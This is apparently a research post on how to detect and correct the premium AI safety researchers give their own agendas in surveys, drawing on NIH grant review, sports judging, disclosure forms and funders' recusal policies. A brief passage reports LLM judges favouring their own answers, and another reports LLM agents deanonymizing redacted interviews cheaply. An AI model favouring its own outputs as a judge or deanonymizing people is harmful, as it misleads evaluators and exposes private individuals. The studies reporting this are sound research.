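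Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had the same number of related reviewers but different numbers of permanent ones. If two applicants each have one related reviewer and only the first applicant's is permanent, the first has a more influential reviewer, but nothing suggests that the first is a better scientist. Li found that each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, from 21.4% to about 22.1%. Improving the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation would have had the same effect.

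That figure still mixes favouritism with knowledge. Li separated them with a regression, which in simplified form is:

chance of funding = *a* + *b* × quality + *c* × relatedness + *d* × (relatedness × quality)

A biased reviewer helps related applicants regardless of the quality of their work, and *c* measures this effect. Knowledge of related applicants' work leads a reviewer to help the good ones and hurt the bad ones, so *d* measures how much more closely the committee's decisions follow quality when the reviewer is related to the applicant.

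The regression needs a measure of quality for rejected applications too. Li could construct one because R01 applicants often propose research they have nearly finished, and tend to publish it even if NIH turns them down. She looked for papers the applicant published within a year of the review that shared words with the application's title, then counted their citations up to 2008. Funded and unfunded applications with the same score did about equally well on this measure, so the grant money doesn't seem to have inflated it.

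The study found effects of both favouritism and reviewers' knowledge. Committees' decisions followed quality over 50% more closely when an applicant had a related permanent member. In most of the analyses in the published version's supplementary tables, an additional related permanent reviewer raised the chance of scoring above the funding cutoff by 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points for the best quarter of applications. The effect was usually close to zero for the worst quarter. Favouritism and knowledge both help a strong application, but they roughly cancel out for a weak one.

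Li then estimated the effect of treating related applicants as if they were unrelated, which would remove both the committees' bias and their extra knowledge. The quality of funded research, measured by later publications and citations, would fall by 2 to 3%. The net benefit of the insiders' knowledge is therefore small, and in the published version Li claims only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li adds that the bias is still a problem because a field that seems closed to outsiders can discourage talented newcomers.

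For a donor, Li's study is the best evidence that discarding insiders' opinions can do harm, but three differences limit how well it applies to AI safety. First, NIH bars reviewers from discussing or voting on applications from their coauthors, advisers and colleagues, so Li measured how reviewers treat other people's work in their own area. That resembles an interpretability researcher rating interpretability as a whole, but it is much weaker evidence about how employees rate their employer.

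Li's 3.1% is the extra effect of having a permanent related reviewer instead of a temporary one. If temporary members also favour related work, the full effect of having a related reviewer is larger. NIH destroys the records of individual scores after each meeting, so no one can work out how much each reviewer raised their scores.

The biggest difference from AI safety is that Li could check reviewers' judgments against citations. AI safety papers are also cited, but insiders who can predict that an agenda's papers will be popular may not know whether the agenda will reduce the risk from AI.

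By contrast, *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* (2016) cites a blinded experiment in which reviewers were harsher on applications closer to their own expertise.

### What a randomized experiment could add

Li had to rely on an accident of how NIH staffs its committees, but the organizer of a survey could randomize. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Boudreau (2026) reviews 52 published experiments run inside working peer-review systems at journals, conferences and funding agencies. Boudreau treats an evaluation as depending on the submission, its author, the reviewer, the rules of the system and noise. Experimenters can hold some of these fixed and vary another, for instance by hiding authors' names or sending the same paper to different reviewers.

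If an organizer sent the same proposals to randomly chosen insiders and outsiders, any systematic difference in their scores would come from who the reviewers were. This would show that insiders score higher, but not that they score *too* high. Boudreau notes that the experiments can't assess bias relative to a submission's true quality because they don't observe that quality.

It also wouldn't reveal which trait of insiders raises their scores. A reviewer's expertise, standards, tastes and earlier contact with similar work come together. An experimenter can't give someone ten years of commitment to interpretability without also giving them ten years of knowledge about it. Even experts may disagree because they have specialized in different things, so their disagreement isn't proof of bias.

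An experiment could vary what respondents stand to gain, though, by telling a random half that a large donor would act on the results. If only that half rated their own agendas higher, the potential gain would be the cause, because both halves would have about the same knowledge and convictions.

Boudreau concludes that many interventions changed how reviewers took part or how much effort they made, but had much less effect on their verdicts. The verdicts depended more on who the reviewers were and what they knew, so whom a survey invites matters more than how it words an appeal for honesty. Boudreau also concludes that peer review is better at filtering out unacceptable work than at ranking good work. If the same is true of surveys of agendas, a donor can put more weight on an agenda being near the bottom than on whether it came second or fifth.

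### The sizes on a common scale

The three studies measured different things, so any conversion to a common scale is rough. One method is to divide each effect by the standard deviation of whatever the evaluators were judging. For example, the places from 1 to 25 have a standard deviation of 7.2, so two places are 0.28 standard deviations. Another method is to express each effect as a share of its whole scale and multiply that share by 4, the range of the 1-to-5 scale common in AI safety surveys.

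| Study | What the evaluator favoured | Measured effect | In standard deviations | On a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotchen and Potoski | Own team | Over 2 places out of 25 | Over 0.28 | Over 0.33 |
| Kotchen and Potoski | Teams in own conference | Almost 1 place out of 25 | Almost 0.14 | Almost 0.17 |
| Ma and colleagues | Own contribution | 0.53 points out of 10 | Not available | 0.21 |
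| Li | Applicants in own area | 3.1% better chance of funding | 0.25 | No equivalent |

The football and NIH results are less comparable than their similar sizes in standard deviations suggest. The coaches' figure measures how much a single voter favours his own team, whereas Li's measures how much one additional influential reader changes the decision of a committee of about 30 people. Li's figure also reflects both knowledge and bias.

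Taken at face value, the last column suggests an own-work premium of about 0.2 to 0.35 points. That is much less than the 0.8 in the invented example of agendas A and B, and too small to have reversed the ranking there.

But the student figure depends heavily on the choice of conversion. The students gave marks near the top of the scale, and when they marked themselves they added about 70% of the points still available. If outsiders give an agenda 3.6 out of 5, 1.4 points are still available, and at that rate insiders would add about 1.0. The same data therefore support a premium of 0.2 or 1.0 points, depending on whether people add a fixed share of the whole scale or of the points still available. I'd be wary of correcting a survey's results by subtracting a single number taken from these studies.

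Even a premium of 0.33 could explain debate's narrow lead over iterated distillation and amplification in O'Brien and colleagues' survey, if four of debate's ten raters worked on debate and none of the other area's raters worked on that area.

### What would be different in an AI safety survey

Respondents to an AI safety survey usually have less to gain from a single rating than coaches or students do. If ten people rate an agenda, one of them can raise its mean by at most 0.4 by giving a 5 instead of a 1. A donor then has to notice the result and act on it, and may fund a different team working on the same agenda. This should limit deliberate exaggeration, except perhaps among people whose organization works on only one agenda and is short of money. Respondents may still favour their own agendas, since the NIH reviewers favoured their own area even though they weren't voting on their own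 grants.

Anonymity probably has the opposite effect. The coaches' final ballots of each season were public in the years that Kotchen and Potoski studied, so a coach who ranked his team absurdly high risked ridicule. An anonymous researcher doesn't run that risk. But anonymity could also reduce the high ratings that people give to look loyal, because employees who think their lab's main agenda is failing can say so without being named. None of the three studies compared public with anonymous ratings, so they don't show which effect is larger.

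Rating research agendas also leaves more room for favouritism, because a generous rating is easier to justify, to oneself and to others, when no result can contradict it. Coaches vote on teams whose wins and losses are public, and students have seen at least some of their teammates' work. A researcher who calls an agenda promising is making a prediction that may never be tested.

Strong convictions would probably affect the measured gap the most. The students were taking a course, and every group had the same kind of assignment. But AI safety researchers often choose an agenda because they think it matters more than the alternatives, and many could earn more elsewhere. In the earlier toy case, this kind of choice produced a gap of half a point without any favouritism, more than the coaches' two places would be on a five-point scale.

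## Recording stakes and estimating their effect

Survey organizers can most easily identify self-ratings by asking the raters. Conferences and medical journals already ask their authors and reviewers similar questions.

### What to ask

| Question | Use |
|---|---|
| Who employs you, and who else has employed you in the last three years? Do you still hold shares in any of them? | Flags ratings of current and former employers |
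| Which of the listed agendas have you worked on in the last two years? | Flags self-ratings of agendas |
| Who is the main funder of your work? | Shows who shares a funder with an organization they rate |
| Which grant or job applications do you have pending? | Flags people who could soon gain from a good result |
| For each item you rate: is a partner, relative, close friend, adviser or frequent collaborator involved in it? | Keeps friends' ratings out of the outsider baseline |
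| For each item you rate: how well do you know this work? | Allows comparisons between equally well-informed people |

The time limits have precedents. ICML, a major machine learning conference, looks at the last three years of a reviewer's career and also asks about family, close personal relationships, PhD advisers and recent collaborators. In medicine, a disclosure framework from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) goes back 24 months, and EASE's *Declaration of competing interests*, written for science editors, goes back 36. It's worth asking for the year a job or project ended, so the analyst can try several cut-offs.

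Surveys rarely ask about pending grant applications, but a researcher waiting for a funder's decision may have more to gain from a good rating than one whose grant runs for another three years. An older form for medical journals, ICMJE (2018), listed pending grants alongside grants already won, and separated money paid to the author from money paid to the author's institution. The same separation would help here, because an independent researcher may live on a grant that would make little difference to a tenured professor's income.

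People leave things off disclosure forms for innocent reasons. *A Disclosure Form for Work Submitted to Medical Journals* (2020) lists disagreement about what is relevant, confusion over definitions, oversight, and some authors' fear that readers will take any entry as a sign of wrongdoing. A survey can avoid some of these omissions by asking factual questions, such as "Have you worked at Redwood Research since 2023?", instead of "Do you have a conflict of interest regarding Redwood Research?", which requires respondents to judge their own bias.

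Questions about a rater's stake in an item should appear next to that item's rating. O'Brien and colleagues put their background questions at the end, and 10 of their 53 respondents skipped them. The analyst should treat a blank answer as unknown, because counting it as "no stake" would put some insiders into the outsider baseline.

### Why these answers threaten anonymity

In a small field, giving an employer and an agenda on a form can be enough to identify someone. More than half of the 70 or so groups doing technical AI safety research in 2025 had an estimated five people or fewer, and some agendas are just as small. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025) puts the learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, at three people, though its reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry.

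Researchers who expect colleagues or funders to see their answers may skip the survey or rate their own employer higher than they think it deserves.

Raters may still be identifiable after their names are deleted. According to *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), a person can be identifiable if someone can single out their record or link it to other information, including what friends and colleagues know. The ICO recommends imagining a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who has internet access and is willing to ask around. Here, the intruder could be a researcher who wants to know who gave their agenda a low rating.

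People can also be identified from their ratings. In 2006, Netflix published the film ratings of 500,000 subscribers without their names, and researchers identified some of them by comparing the data with ratings on a public film website. A researcher who has ranked ten agendas in a blog post could be identified in the same way.

AI has made it cheap to identify people in anonymized data, especially when the data include free text. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 partly redacted interviews about how people use AI at work, 125 of them with scientists. Tianshi Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used AI models with web search on the 24 scientists' interviews that mentioned a publication, and traced six to specific works. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization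 with LLMs*, tried 33 of the scientists and judged that their agent had correctly identified nine. *AgentDoxx* (2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews. A first pass with a small model produced a high-confidence candidate for 124 of them, though a candidate isn't always the right person.

### How to protect respondents

One remedy is to publish only broad categories. The ICO describes a standard called k-anonymity, under which every published combination of traits must fit at least *k* people. Suppose a survey of 53 people publishes each respondent's category, from a list of 20, and type of employer, from a list of four. That makes 80 possible combinations, so many respondents would be alone in theirs. Five broad categories and three types of employer would make 15 combinations, with an average of 3.5 people in each. Some would still contain only one person, and the organizer would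 have to merge those with others.

Publishing only broad categories protects respondents, but measuring the premium requires someone to keep their detailed answers. If the survey asks about debate and the organizer knows only that a respondent works on "oversight", nobody can tell whether that respondent's rating of debate is a self-rating.

That could be a trusted third party, preferably from outside the field and certainly not a funder that respondents apply to. Respondents would send their ratings to the organizer and their answers about stakes to the third party, with the same random code on both. The third party would match the two files, run the analysis and return only the results. It shouldn't return a list of which ratings are self-ratings, because a row with a single "yes" next to the learning-theoretic agenda would narrow the respondent down to about three people.

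The arrangement reduces the risk but doesn't make the data anonymous. The ICO still counts the records as personal data as long as someone keeps the key. The law firm Burges Salmon makes the same point about third parties in its summary of the regulator's draft guidance on research. A key-holder can also have a security breach. OpenReview, the platform several machine learning conferences use for peer review, had a security incident that exposed the identities of some people involved in reviewing, and NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* (2025) responded to it. Destroying the key after the analysis would limit the damage, but then nobody could follow the same respondents from one survey to the next.

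Publishing only summaries helps too, as long as the groups aren't too small. Suppose ten people give an agenda a mean rating of 3.9, and the organizer also publishes a mean of 3.78 for the nine outsiders. The ten ratings add up to 39 and the outsiders' nine add up to 34, so the one insider gave a 5. A sensible rule would be to publish separate means only if each group has at least five people, and otherwise to report one premium for the whole survey.

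Secrecy may also make raters less careful. *Judging the Judges* (2018) cites research on figure skating and notes that judges' bias towards skaters from their own country increased, as did vote trading, after the sport's governing body stopped revealing which judge had given which mark. It adds that the governing body dropped this policy after disputed results at the 2014 Winter Olympics. Other scoring rules changed when judging became anonymous, so anonymity may not have been the only cause of the increases. A survey can keep respondents' names from the public and still warn them that the third party will compare their self-ratings with everyone else's.

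### A simple model of a rating

Once the third party knows who has a stake in what, it can estimate the premium with a model that breaks each rating into four parts:

rating = item quality + rater generosity + premium × self + error

*Item quality* is the raters' consensus on how good an item is, and the whole field could be wrong. *Rater generosity* is measured relative to the average rater. *Self* is 1 when people rate their own work and 0 otherwise, so the *premium* is added only to self-ratings. *Error* covers everything else, including careless clicks and one person's unusual opinion of one item.

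Psychologists have long used a similar model to study how people see each other. In the version David Kenny describes, one person's impression of another consists of the group average, a target effect (how everyone sees that person), a perceiver effect (how the rater sees everyone) and a relationship effect (whatever is unique to the pair). Kwan, John and colleagues (2004) applied the idea to people's views of themselves. Researchers had been measuring self-enhancement by asking either whether people see themselves more favourably than they see others, or whether they see themselves more favourably than others see them. The two measures can give different results. The first counts people who are better than the rest as self-enhancers even if they aren't vain, and the second does the same to people who rate everyone generously.

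The invented ratings below show how the model deals with both problems. Ruth works on interpretability, Omar on evaluations, and Jin on debate. Paula works on none of these. Self-ratings are in bold.

| Rater | Interpretability | Evaluations | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | **5** | 4 | 3 |
| Omar | 4 | **5** | 4 |
| Jin | 3 | 4 | **4** |
| Paula | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Ruth rates interpretability 1.5 points above her average for the other two agendas, but it might be the better agenda. She also rates it 2 points higher than the other three raters do, but she might rate all agendas generously.

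The raw averages are also misleading. The three self-ratings average 4.67 and the nine outsider ratings average 3.22, a gap of 1.44 points. Much of that gap arises because Paula rates everything low and has no self-rating, so her low ratings reduce only the outsider average.

To allow for generosity, compare each person's self-rating with the same person's other ratings:

- Ruth: 5 − 3.5 = 1.5
- Omar: 5 − 4 = 1.0
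- Jin: 4 − 3.5 = 0.5

The estimated premium is the average of these differences, 1.0. Differences in item quality cancel out because each agenda appears once as somebody's own work and twice as a comparison. This averaging won't work for real surveys, which have gaps and unequal groups, but a standard regression with one term for each item and one for each rater will handle them. On this table, the regression also gives 1.0.

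The regression also estimates a score of 3.75 for evaluations and finds Omar 0.67 points more generous than average, so it predicts that he will rate his own agenda 3.75 + 0.67 + 1.0 = 5.42. The form only goes up to 5, which leaves an error of −0.42. If the scale caps many insiders' ratings like this, the estimated premium will be too low.

Twelve ratings give only a rough estimate of the premium, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 1.7 points. If real ratings typically differ from the model's predictions by about one point, a survey in which 50 researchers, ten from each of five agendas, rate all five could estimate the premium to within about 0.3 points. If each rated only their own agenda and one other, the margin would be about 0.4. Asking each researcher for more than four extra ratings helps only a little, while recruiting more researchers helps much more. The football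 and student results suggested a premium of perhaps 0.2 to 0.35 points, which a survey of 50 people could easily fail to detect.

### Why people have to rate more than their own work

Suppose Ruth, Omar and Jin had rated only their own agendas, giving marks of 5, 5 and 4. These ratings would fit equally well with a premium of zero and agendas worth 5, 5 and 4, or with a premium of 1 and agendas worth 4, 4 and 3. Because every self-rating includes the premium and there are no other ratings to compare them with, no amount of such data or statistical analysis could separate the premium from quality.

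A single rating of somebody else's agenda isn't much better. If Paula had rated only interpretability, her 2 could mean that she thinks little of it or that she rates everything harshly. To estimate how generously each person rates, the model needs ratings from them on at least two items, including some outside their own work.

The organizer should choose those extra items at random from the ones a respondent knows well enough to judge. If respondents choose, they may pick agendas they like or ones their friends work on, which would raise the outsider ratings and make the premium look smaller than it is.

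The same model can also include terms for former staff, close friends and people with the same funder. Each term needs enough raters with that tie, and some ties may be too rare to measure. The premium could also differ between agendas, but with three or four self-ratings for each, separate estimates would mostly be noise.

Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, used this kind of model to estimate how much judges in freeski halfpipe favor athletes from their own country. They analyzed 29,383 scores, each out of 100, and adjusted for the quality of each run and each judge's generosity in each season. Up to 2018, when every judge's score counted, judges added 0.365 points for athletes from their own country. That is about a sixth of the usual spread between judges marking the same run, so it would be very hard to detect without a large dataset. In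 ski jumping, *The Impact of Age on Nationality Bias* (2018) found that judges added about 0.07 style points for athletes from their own country, or one-twelfth of a standard deviation.

### Telling self-interest from knowledge and conviction

Self-interest is only one possible explanation for a one-point premium in a survey. The premium includes Ruth's special enthusiasm for interpretability, whether she acquired it before or after she joined, and whether it comes from her salary, her friends or her experiments. Several tests can narrow down the causes, though none can isolate self-interest completely.

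#### Job changes

If Ruth joined interpretability because she already thought it was the best agenda, she would have given it a 5 while she was still working on something else. If her rating rose from 4 to 5 after she was hired, her earlier opinion can't explain the rise. The organizer would have to subtract any change in interpretability's ratings among people who didn't move, since the field may have produced good results that year, which could raise anyone's rating.

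A rise in Ruth's rating after she joined could still come from what she learned on the inside or from liking her new colleagues. Her opinion may also have been improving already, which led her to apply. Forced moves avoid that last problem. When the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford closed in 2024, its researchers lost their employer regardless of what they thought of its work. If a survey had recorded their ratings before and after, it would have been hard to explain a sudden drop by a change of mind that made them leave. But many of them presumably continued the same research elsewhere, so they still had a stake in the agenda. Even a large survey would catch only a few moves a year.

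#### People who didn't choose their project

A fellowship could assign trainees by lottery to one of several projects they would accept, and companies sometimes move whole teams for business reasons. If people who end up on an agenda this way rate it higher than people who don't, their earlier convictions can't be the cause. But the higher ratings could come from learning more about the agenda, making friends there, or hoping for a job in it.

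Ski judging is a natural version of this test, because judges don't choose their nationality out of admiration for that country's halfpipe skiers. The extra points they give skiers from their own country must come from something else, such as loyalty, pressure from home or a taste for the style they grew up with.

Krumer and colleagues also have some evidence on whether judges simply prefer their compatriots' style. Before 2019, judges in the men's events added 0.64 points for compatriots in finals but only 0.21 in qualifying rounds, where less was at stake. From the 2019 season, the organizers dropped the highest and lowest scores for each run, and the extra points for compatriots across all events fell from 0.365 to 0.125. A judge who simply prefers a compatriot's style should prefer it under either rule. But the overall fall was small enough to be due to chance, and the women's events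 didn't show the same clear difference between finals and qualifying. The organizers also later introduced an automatic alert for unusual scores, which may also have restrained the judges.

#### Former staff

Former employees know the work from the inside but usually have less to gain from praising it. If they rate an agenda as highly as current staff do, current salaries probably don't explain why staff rate it higher than outsiders do. If their ratings are close to the outsiders', self-interest becomes a more plausible explanation.

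But people who leave aren't a random sample. Some left because they lost faith in the work, which would lower their ratings, and others left on good terms and remain loyal. Their knowledge also goes out of date. The question about shares matters most for former staff, since some still hold them.

#### Written reasons

Respondents could explain their highest and lowest ratings in a few sentences, and readers who don't know who wrote each explanation could score how specific and checkable it is. An insider who says that a method found planted flaws in three of four test models offers much more knowledge than one who says that the field is neglected and the team is excellent.

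The quality of a respondent's reasons doesn't prove what their motives are. People can find respectable arguments for conclusions that suit them, and experts are probably better at this than most. Respondents with good motives may still give vague reasons because they are in a hurry or can't reveal unpublished results. Written reasons are also the part of a survey most likely to identify people, as the interviews with scientists showed, so the third party should keep them private.

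#### Later outcomes

The organizer can also ask for predictions that will be settled in a year or two, such as whether an interpretability team will find a goal that another team has secretly trained into a model. Suppose insiders give such events an average probability of 70% and outsiders give them 40%. If 45% of the events happen, the insiders were too optimistic, but if 68% happen, they knew something that the outsiders didn't.

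Of these tests, only this one can show whether the insiders' ratings are wrong as well as different from other people's. A talk at the University of Lausanne, *Self-enhancement*, makes the same distinction between bias and error. Many people rate themselves above average, but only some of them are mistaken.

However, the test doesn't show why insiders are too optimistic, because sincere believers make the same mistake as people protecting their jobs. The outcomes known within two years are also only proxies for what donors care about, as citations were in Li's study of medical grants.

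#### Predictions of what others will say

Respondents could also predict the average rating that people outside an agenda will give it. In the invented table, Ruth gives interpretability a 5, and the other three raters give it an average of 3. If she predicts 4.5, she doesn't realize how unusual her opinion is, so deliberate promotion looks less likely. If she predicts 3, she knows that she disagrees with the others, and she may have information they lack or may be exaggerating to make up for their low ratings.

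Ruth's guess may reflect her own opinion more than knowledge of her colleagues. Kenny and DePaulo (1993), in *Do People Know How Others View Them?*, reviewed eight studies with 569 participants and argued that people infer how others see them mainly from how they see themselves. If researchers do the same with their agendas, most insiders will predict high marks, whatever their motives.

#### Choosing the right baseline

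All of these tests need a fair comparison group, and research on AI judges shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. Developers often use a language model to choose the better of two answers, and earlier studies found that models tend to prefer their own answers even when those are worse. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) replaced the judge's own bad answer with an equally bad one from another model. The judges often chose that answer over the better one too, apparently because they were unsure about questions they had got wrong themselves. On average, this effect accounted for about 90% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods. Some models still favoured themselves after the correction.

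Uncertainty could inflate the premium in a survey of researchers as well. People who know little about an agenda may give it a 3 to be safe. If the agenda deserves a 4 and its insiders rate it that way, they will appear to have a one-point premium even though they aren't favouring themselves. Asking respondents how well they know each item makes it possible to compare insiders with outsiders who know the work equally well. This should remove much of the problem, although some of those outsiders will have studied the agenda because they already admired it.

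## Leaving out self-ratings, and whether a small field can afford it

An organizer who can't separate self-interest from knowledge can still require recusal, which means discarding people's ratings of any item they have a stake in. The organizer then doesn't have to estimate how much higher people rate their own work, and donors can easily understand the rule. But each exclusion leaves fewer ratings, and in a field where most people have some tie to many of the organizations, a strict rule can exclude nearly every rater.

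### Recusal rules in use

For the Philosophical Gourmet Report, a few hundred philosophers score PhD programmes on the quality of their staff, and prospective students use the results to decide where to apply. The editors ask evaluators not to score their own department or the one that gave them their highest degree, and delete any such scores they receive. Deleting scores for the old department guards against loyalty, since someone who finished a doctorate twenty years ago may still favour the department despite having little to gain. An AI safety survey could similarly delete former trainees' ratings of MATS.

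Philosophers can leave out self-ratings without losing much data. The sociologist Kieran Healy, in *Ratings and Field Position*, analysed their 2006 survey, which had 269 raters. The median US-based rater scored 81 departments, so excluding two would still leave 79. By contrast, the average respondent to O'Brien and colleagues' survey rated only about ten research areas.

Healy also checked whether raters' own positions affected the ranking. He divided raters into five groups by their department's score, plus a sixth for those from unrated departments, and recalculated the ranking from each group's votes alone. The groups ranked the departments in nearly the same order, hardly differing on the top eight or nine and disagreeing mostly around the middle of the table or a little below. Raters from the lowest-scoring fifth of departments gave consistently higher marks than raters from the top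 fifth, but this barely changed the order. If raters had been promoting departments like their own, the rankings should have diverged more. The comparison can't show how much raters would have favoured their own department, because the editors don't count those scores.

AI safety grantmakers have much smaller panels and leave more to judgment. At the Long-Term Future Fund in 2019, managers with a possible conflict described it in a spreadsheet, and colleagues decided whether they should withdraw from the vote. Up to then, colleagues had always agreed with the manager's own opinion. The draft policy in *Request for Feedback* sorted conflicts into three levels: those a manager must disclose to colleagues, those the fund must also publish, and those that require recusal or block the grant. A later interim policy made withdrawal the default. A conflicted manager tells the chair, stays out of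 the discussion and the vote, and gives up access to the evaluation document so that colleagues can write freely. The manager can still give an opinion, as an outside referee would.

The interim policy makes an exception when recusal would leave nobody able to judge an application. The managers first try to pass the application to another good grantmaker. If that's too difficult, they prefer an evaluation by someone with a conflict of interest to no evaluation or a much worse one. The policy's example is an AI safety researcher whose housemate is the only person who knows the research area. One critic of the fund's approach thought recusal achieves little in such cases, because the remaining managers have to take the recused person's word that the grant is good.

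The Long-Term Future Fund was extending an older policy for the Centre for Effective Altruism's funds, which required managers to stay out of decisions about their own organization unless they were arguing *against* the grant. This exception makes sense for a committee, because an insider who opposes the grant is probably sincere. But a survey shouldn't copy it by keeping only low self-ratings. If outsiders give an agenda 3.6 on average and its four insiders give it 5, 5, 4 and 3, keeping only the 3 would lower the agenda's mean even if all four insiders were honest.

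In a 2021 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, evaluators declared their conflicts at the start and voted on them. Evaluators with a conflict couldn't direct money to the organization or join the discussion of it, except to answer questions. Excluding them does applicants little harm, because the fund tends to support projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, whatever the average opinion. For example, the large recommendation for MIRI in 2025 hardly depended on Soares or on Malo Bourgon, another MIRI leader among the evaluators.

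A survey that averages everyone's ratings doesn't have this safeguard. It also has to treat recusals as missing answers. If two of twelve raters recuse themselves and the software counts them as zeros, the average drops by a sixth.

In 2026 the fund's partner company also started asking other organizations for advice on proposed grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) describes nine organizations that gave a positive or negative opinion, or abstained, on 30 to 35 proposals. The company wanted advice from groups active in the same area as the grants. Three of the four members that agreed to be named had been recommended for funding in the 2025 round. The panel only advises, which limits the harm a conflicted opinion can do.

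Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, considers the supply of reviewers when it handles conflicts of interest. Under its *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*, written when it was called Open Philanthropy, staff who investigate grants keep a list of relatives, partners, close friends, past employers and mentors, and update it at least once a year. The legal team then decides whether a conflict calls for disclosure, an independent reviewer or full recusal, depending partly on whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available. Coefficient Giving still acknowledges at the start of its *Conflict of Interest Policy* that many of its staff have close ties to organizations that benefit from its grants.

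The moderators of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, also struggle to find people without a conflict of interest. In *EA Forum moderator conflict of interest policy*, Cheng (2025) writes that it is hard to exclude every moderator employed by the Centre for Effective Altruism, which pays for the moderation. Cheng, the head moderator, also works there. Under the policy, a moderator from outside the Centre should preferably handle cases involving it, but Cheng admits that she can always influence the decision.

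Some funders exclude organizations instead of people. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund* makes no grants to the Center, which works on s-risk, or to its affiliated projects. The rule doesn't cover everyone close to the Center, and the fund has made small grants for projects that people did with the Center's staff before joining the Center as fellows.

The EA Forum's annual vote on how to divide a pot of donations has the loosest rule. According to *Donation Election 2025* (2025), the organizers watch for large groups voting for their own organizations and may void their votes, but one employee can still rank their employer first. The organizers also allow tactical voting and show a running count. Only the top three candidates get money, so 15 employees could lift an organization that is ten votes short into third place. The organizers would have to judge whether those employees had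 coordinated or had each voted for work they believe in.

The *Conflict of Interest* rule at Project Catalyst, a grant programme for the Cardano blockchain, is at the other extreme. It bars people with a proposal from reviewing any others in the same category. O'Brien and colleagues steered respondents towards the categories they knew best, so this rule would have removed most of their data.

Strict rules can also keep good projects from getting funded. *ACX Grants*, Scott Alexander's grant programme, received 654 applications in 2025 and funded 42. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) lists "complicated conflicts of interest" among the reasons some good ideas were not funded.

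### How many raters the field can supply

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, and another 500 on policy, governance and other non-technical work. Technical staff had been growing by 21% a year and non-technical staff by about 30%. At those rates, the field would have nearly 1,400 people by autumn 2026, about 730 of them technical.

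Several commenters thought the count was too low. One, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, put its technical staff at 18 instead of the 10 in the analysis, and pointed out that many academics work on safety without using the label. But another said that only about a quarter of the 25 people counted at his own institute worked on the relevant risks.

Most technical AI safety researchers won't answer a survey. About 10% of the researchers invited by O'Brien and colleagues responded, and at that rate the whole technical field would produce about 73 responses. AE Studio's 2024 survey got more, from about 125 alignment researchers. A survey could therefore get fifty ratings for every item, but only if the list is short enough for most respondents to rate everything on it.

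Researchers from large agendas would make up a sizable share of any such panel. Organizations that the analysis classifies under interpretability had 122 of the 604 technical staff, and those under evaluations had 100. A random sample of 50 technical researchers would therefore include about ten people from interpretability organizations and eight from evaluations organizations. More of the sample could have a stake in interpretability, since companies such as Google DeepMind, which the analysis puts in a miscellaneous category, also work on it. Organizations classified under AI control, the kind of work Redwood Research does, had only 11 technical staff, so the sample would include about one of them.

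People can also have ties to several organizations at once. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), an attempt to list every organization in the field in spring 2026, found the same names recurring. Nick Fitz, for example, held a senior position at four of them. The notes explain that Fitz and others like him had been funding safety organizations for years and often ended up leading or advising them. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative manages research expenses for 26 research groups, so if an organizer counted administrative support as a stake, its staff couldn't rate any of the 26.

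Shared funding affects even more people, because most of the field's donations come from Coefficient Giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), financed by the investor Jaan Tallinn, recommended more than 80 grants in its 2025 round, including ones to METR, MATS and FAR AI. *SFF is very suboptimal*, by an evaluator from the fund's 2026 round, mentions that Good Ventures, the foundation behind Coefficient Giving, fully funds some organizations.

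### What each exclusion costs

Suppose 50 people rate one agenda on the five-point scale, and their ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point. The standard error, the typical random error in the panel's mean, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of raters. The table shows the effect of increasingly strict exclusion rules.

| People removed | Raters left | Standard error |
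|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 0.14 |
| 12 who work on the agenda | 38 | 0.16 |
| 8 former colleagues as well | 30 | 0.18 |
| 24 who share the agenda's main funder as well | 6 | 0.41 |

If the 12 of 50 raters who work on an agenda inflate their ratings of it by 0.8 points, they raise its mean rating by 0.8 × 12/50 = 0.19 points. Leaving out their ratings eliminates that distortion and increases the standard error by only 0.02.

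Removing the former colleagues brings a further loss of 0.02, which is still small. But they probably have less to gain from a high rating, so removing them is likely to help less.

Removing everyone who shares the main funder would make the survey almost useless. With six raters, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 0.8 points either way. Two agendas rated by separate groups of six would have to differ by more than 1.1 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

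Excluding people with the same philanthropic funder would also skew the panel. Much of it would come from AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute, which employ at least 140 of the 604 technical staff in the 2025 count and mostly don't depend on donors. Many of these staff have a stake in how their own company does.

### When removal makes a result more accurate

An organizer can compare the distortion from keeping self-ratings with the random error from dropping them. The usual measure is expected squared error, which is the square of the distortion plus the square of the standard error. Let *p* be the premium, *s* the own share, *n* the number of raters and *v* the variance of the ratings (the square of their standard deviation). Then the expected squared errors are:

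with self-ratings: (*p* × *s*)² + *v*/*n*

without self-ratings: *v*/(*n* × (1 − *s*))

Setting the first larger than the second and simplifying gives the condition for removal:

*p*² × *s* × (1 − *s*) × *n* > *v*

In the example, the left side is 0.8² × 0.24 × 0.76 × 50 = 5.8, well above the variance of 1, so removing self-ratings reduces the expected squared error, from 0.057 to 0.026.

Removing these 12 people would be justified only if the premium were at least 0.33. The football and student estimates fall on both sides of that figure, so they don't show whether removal would help with 50 raters.

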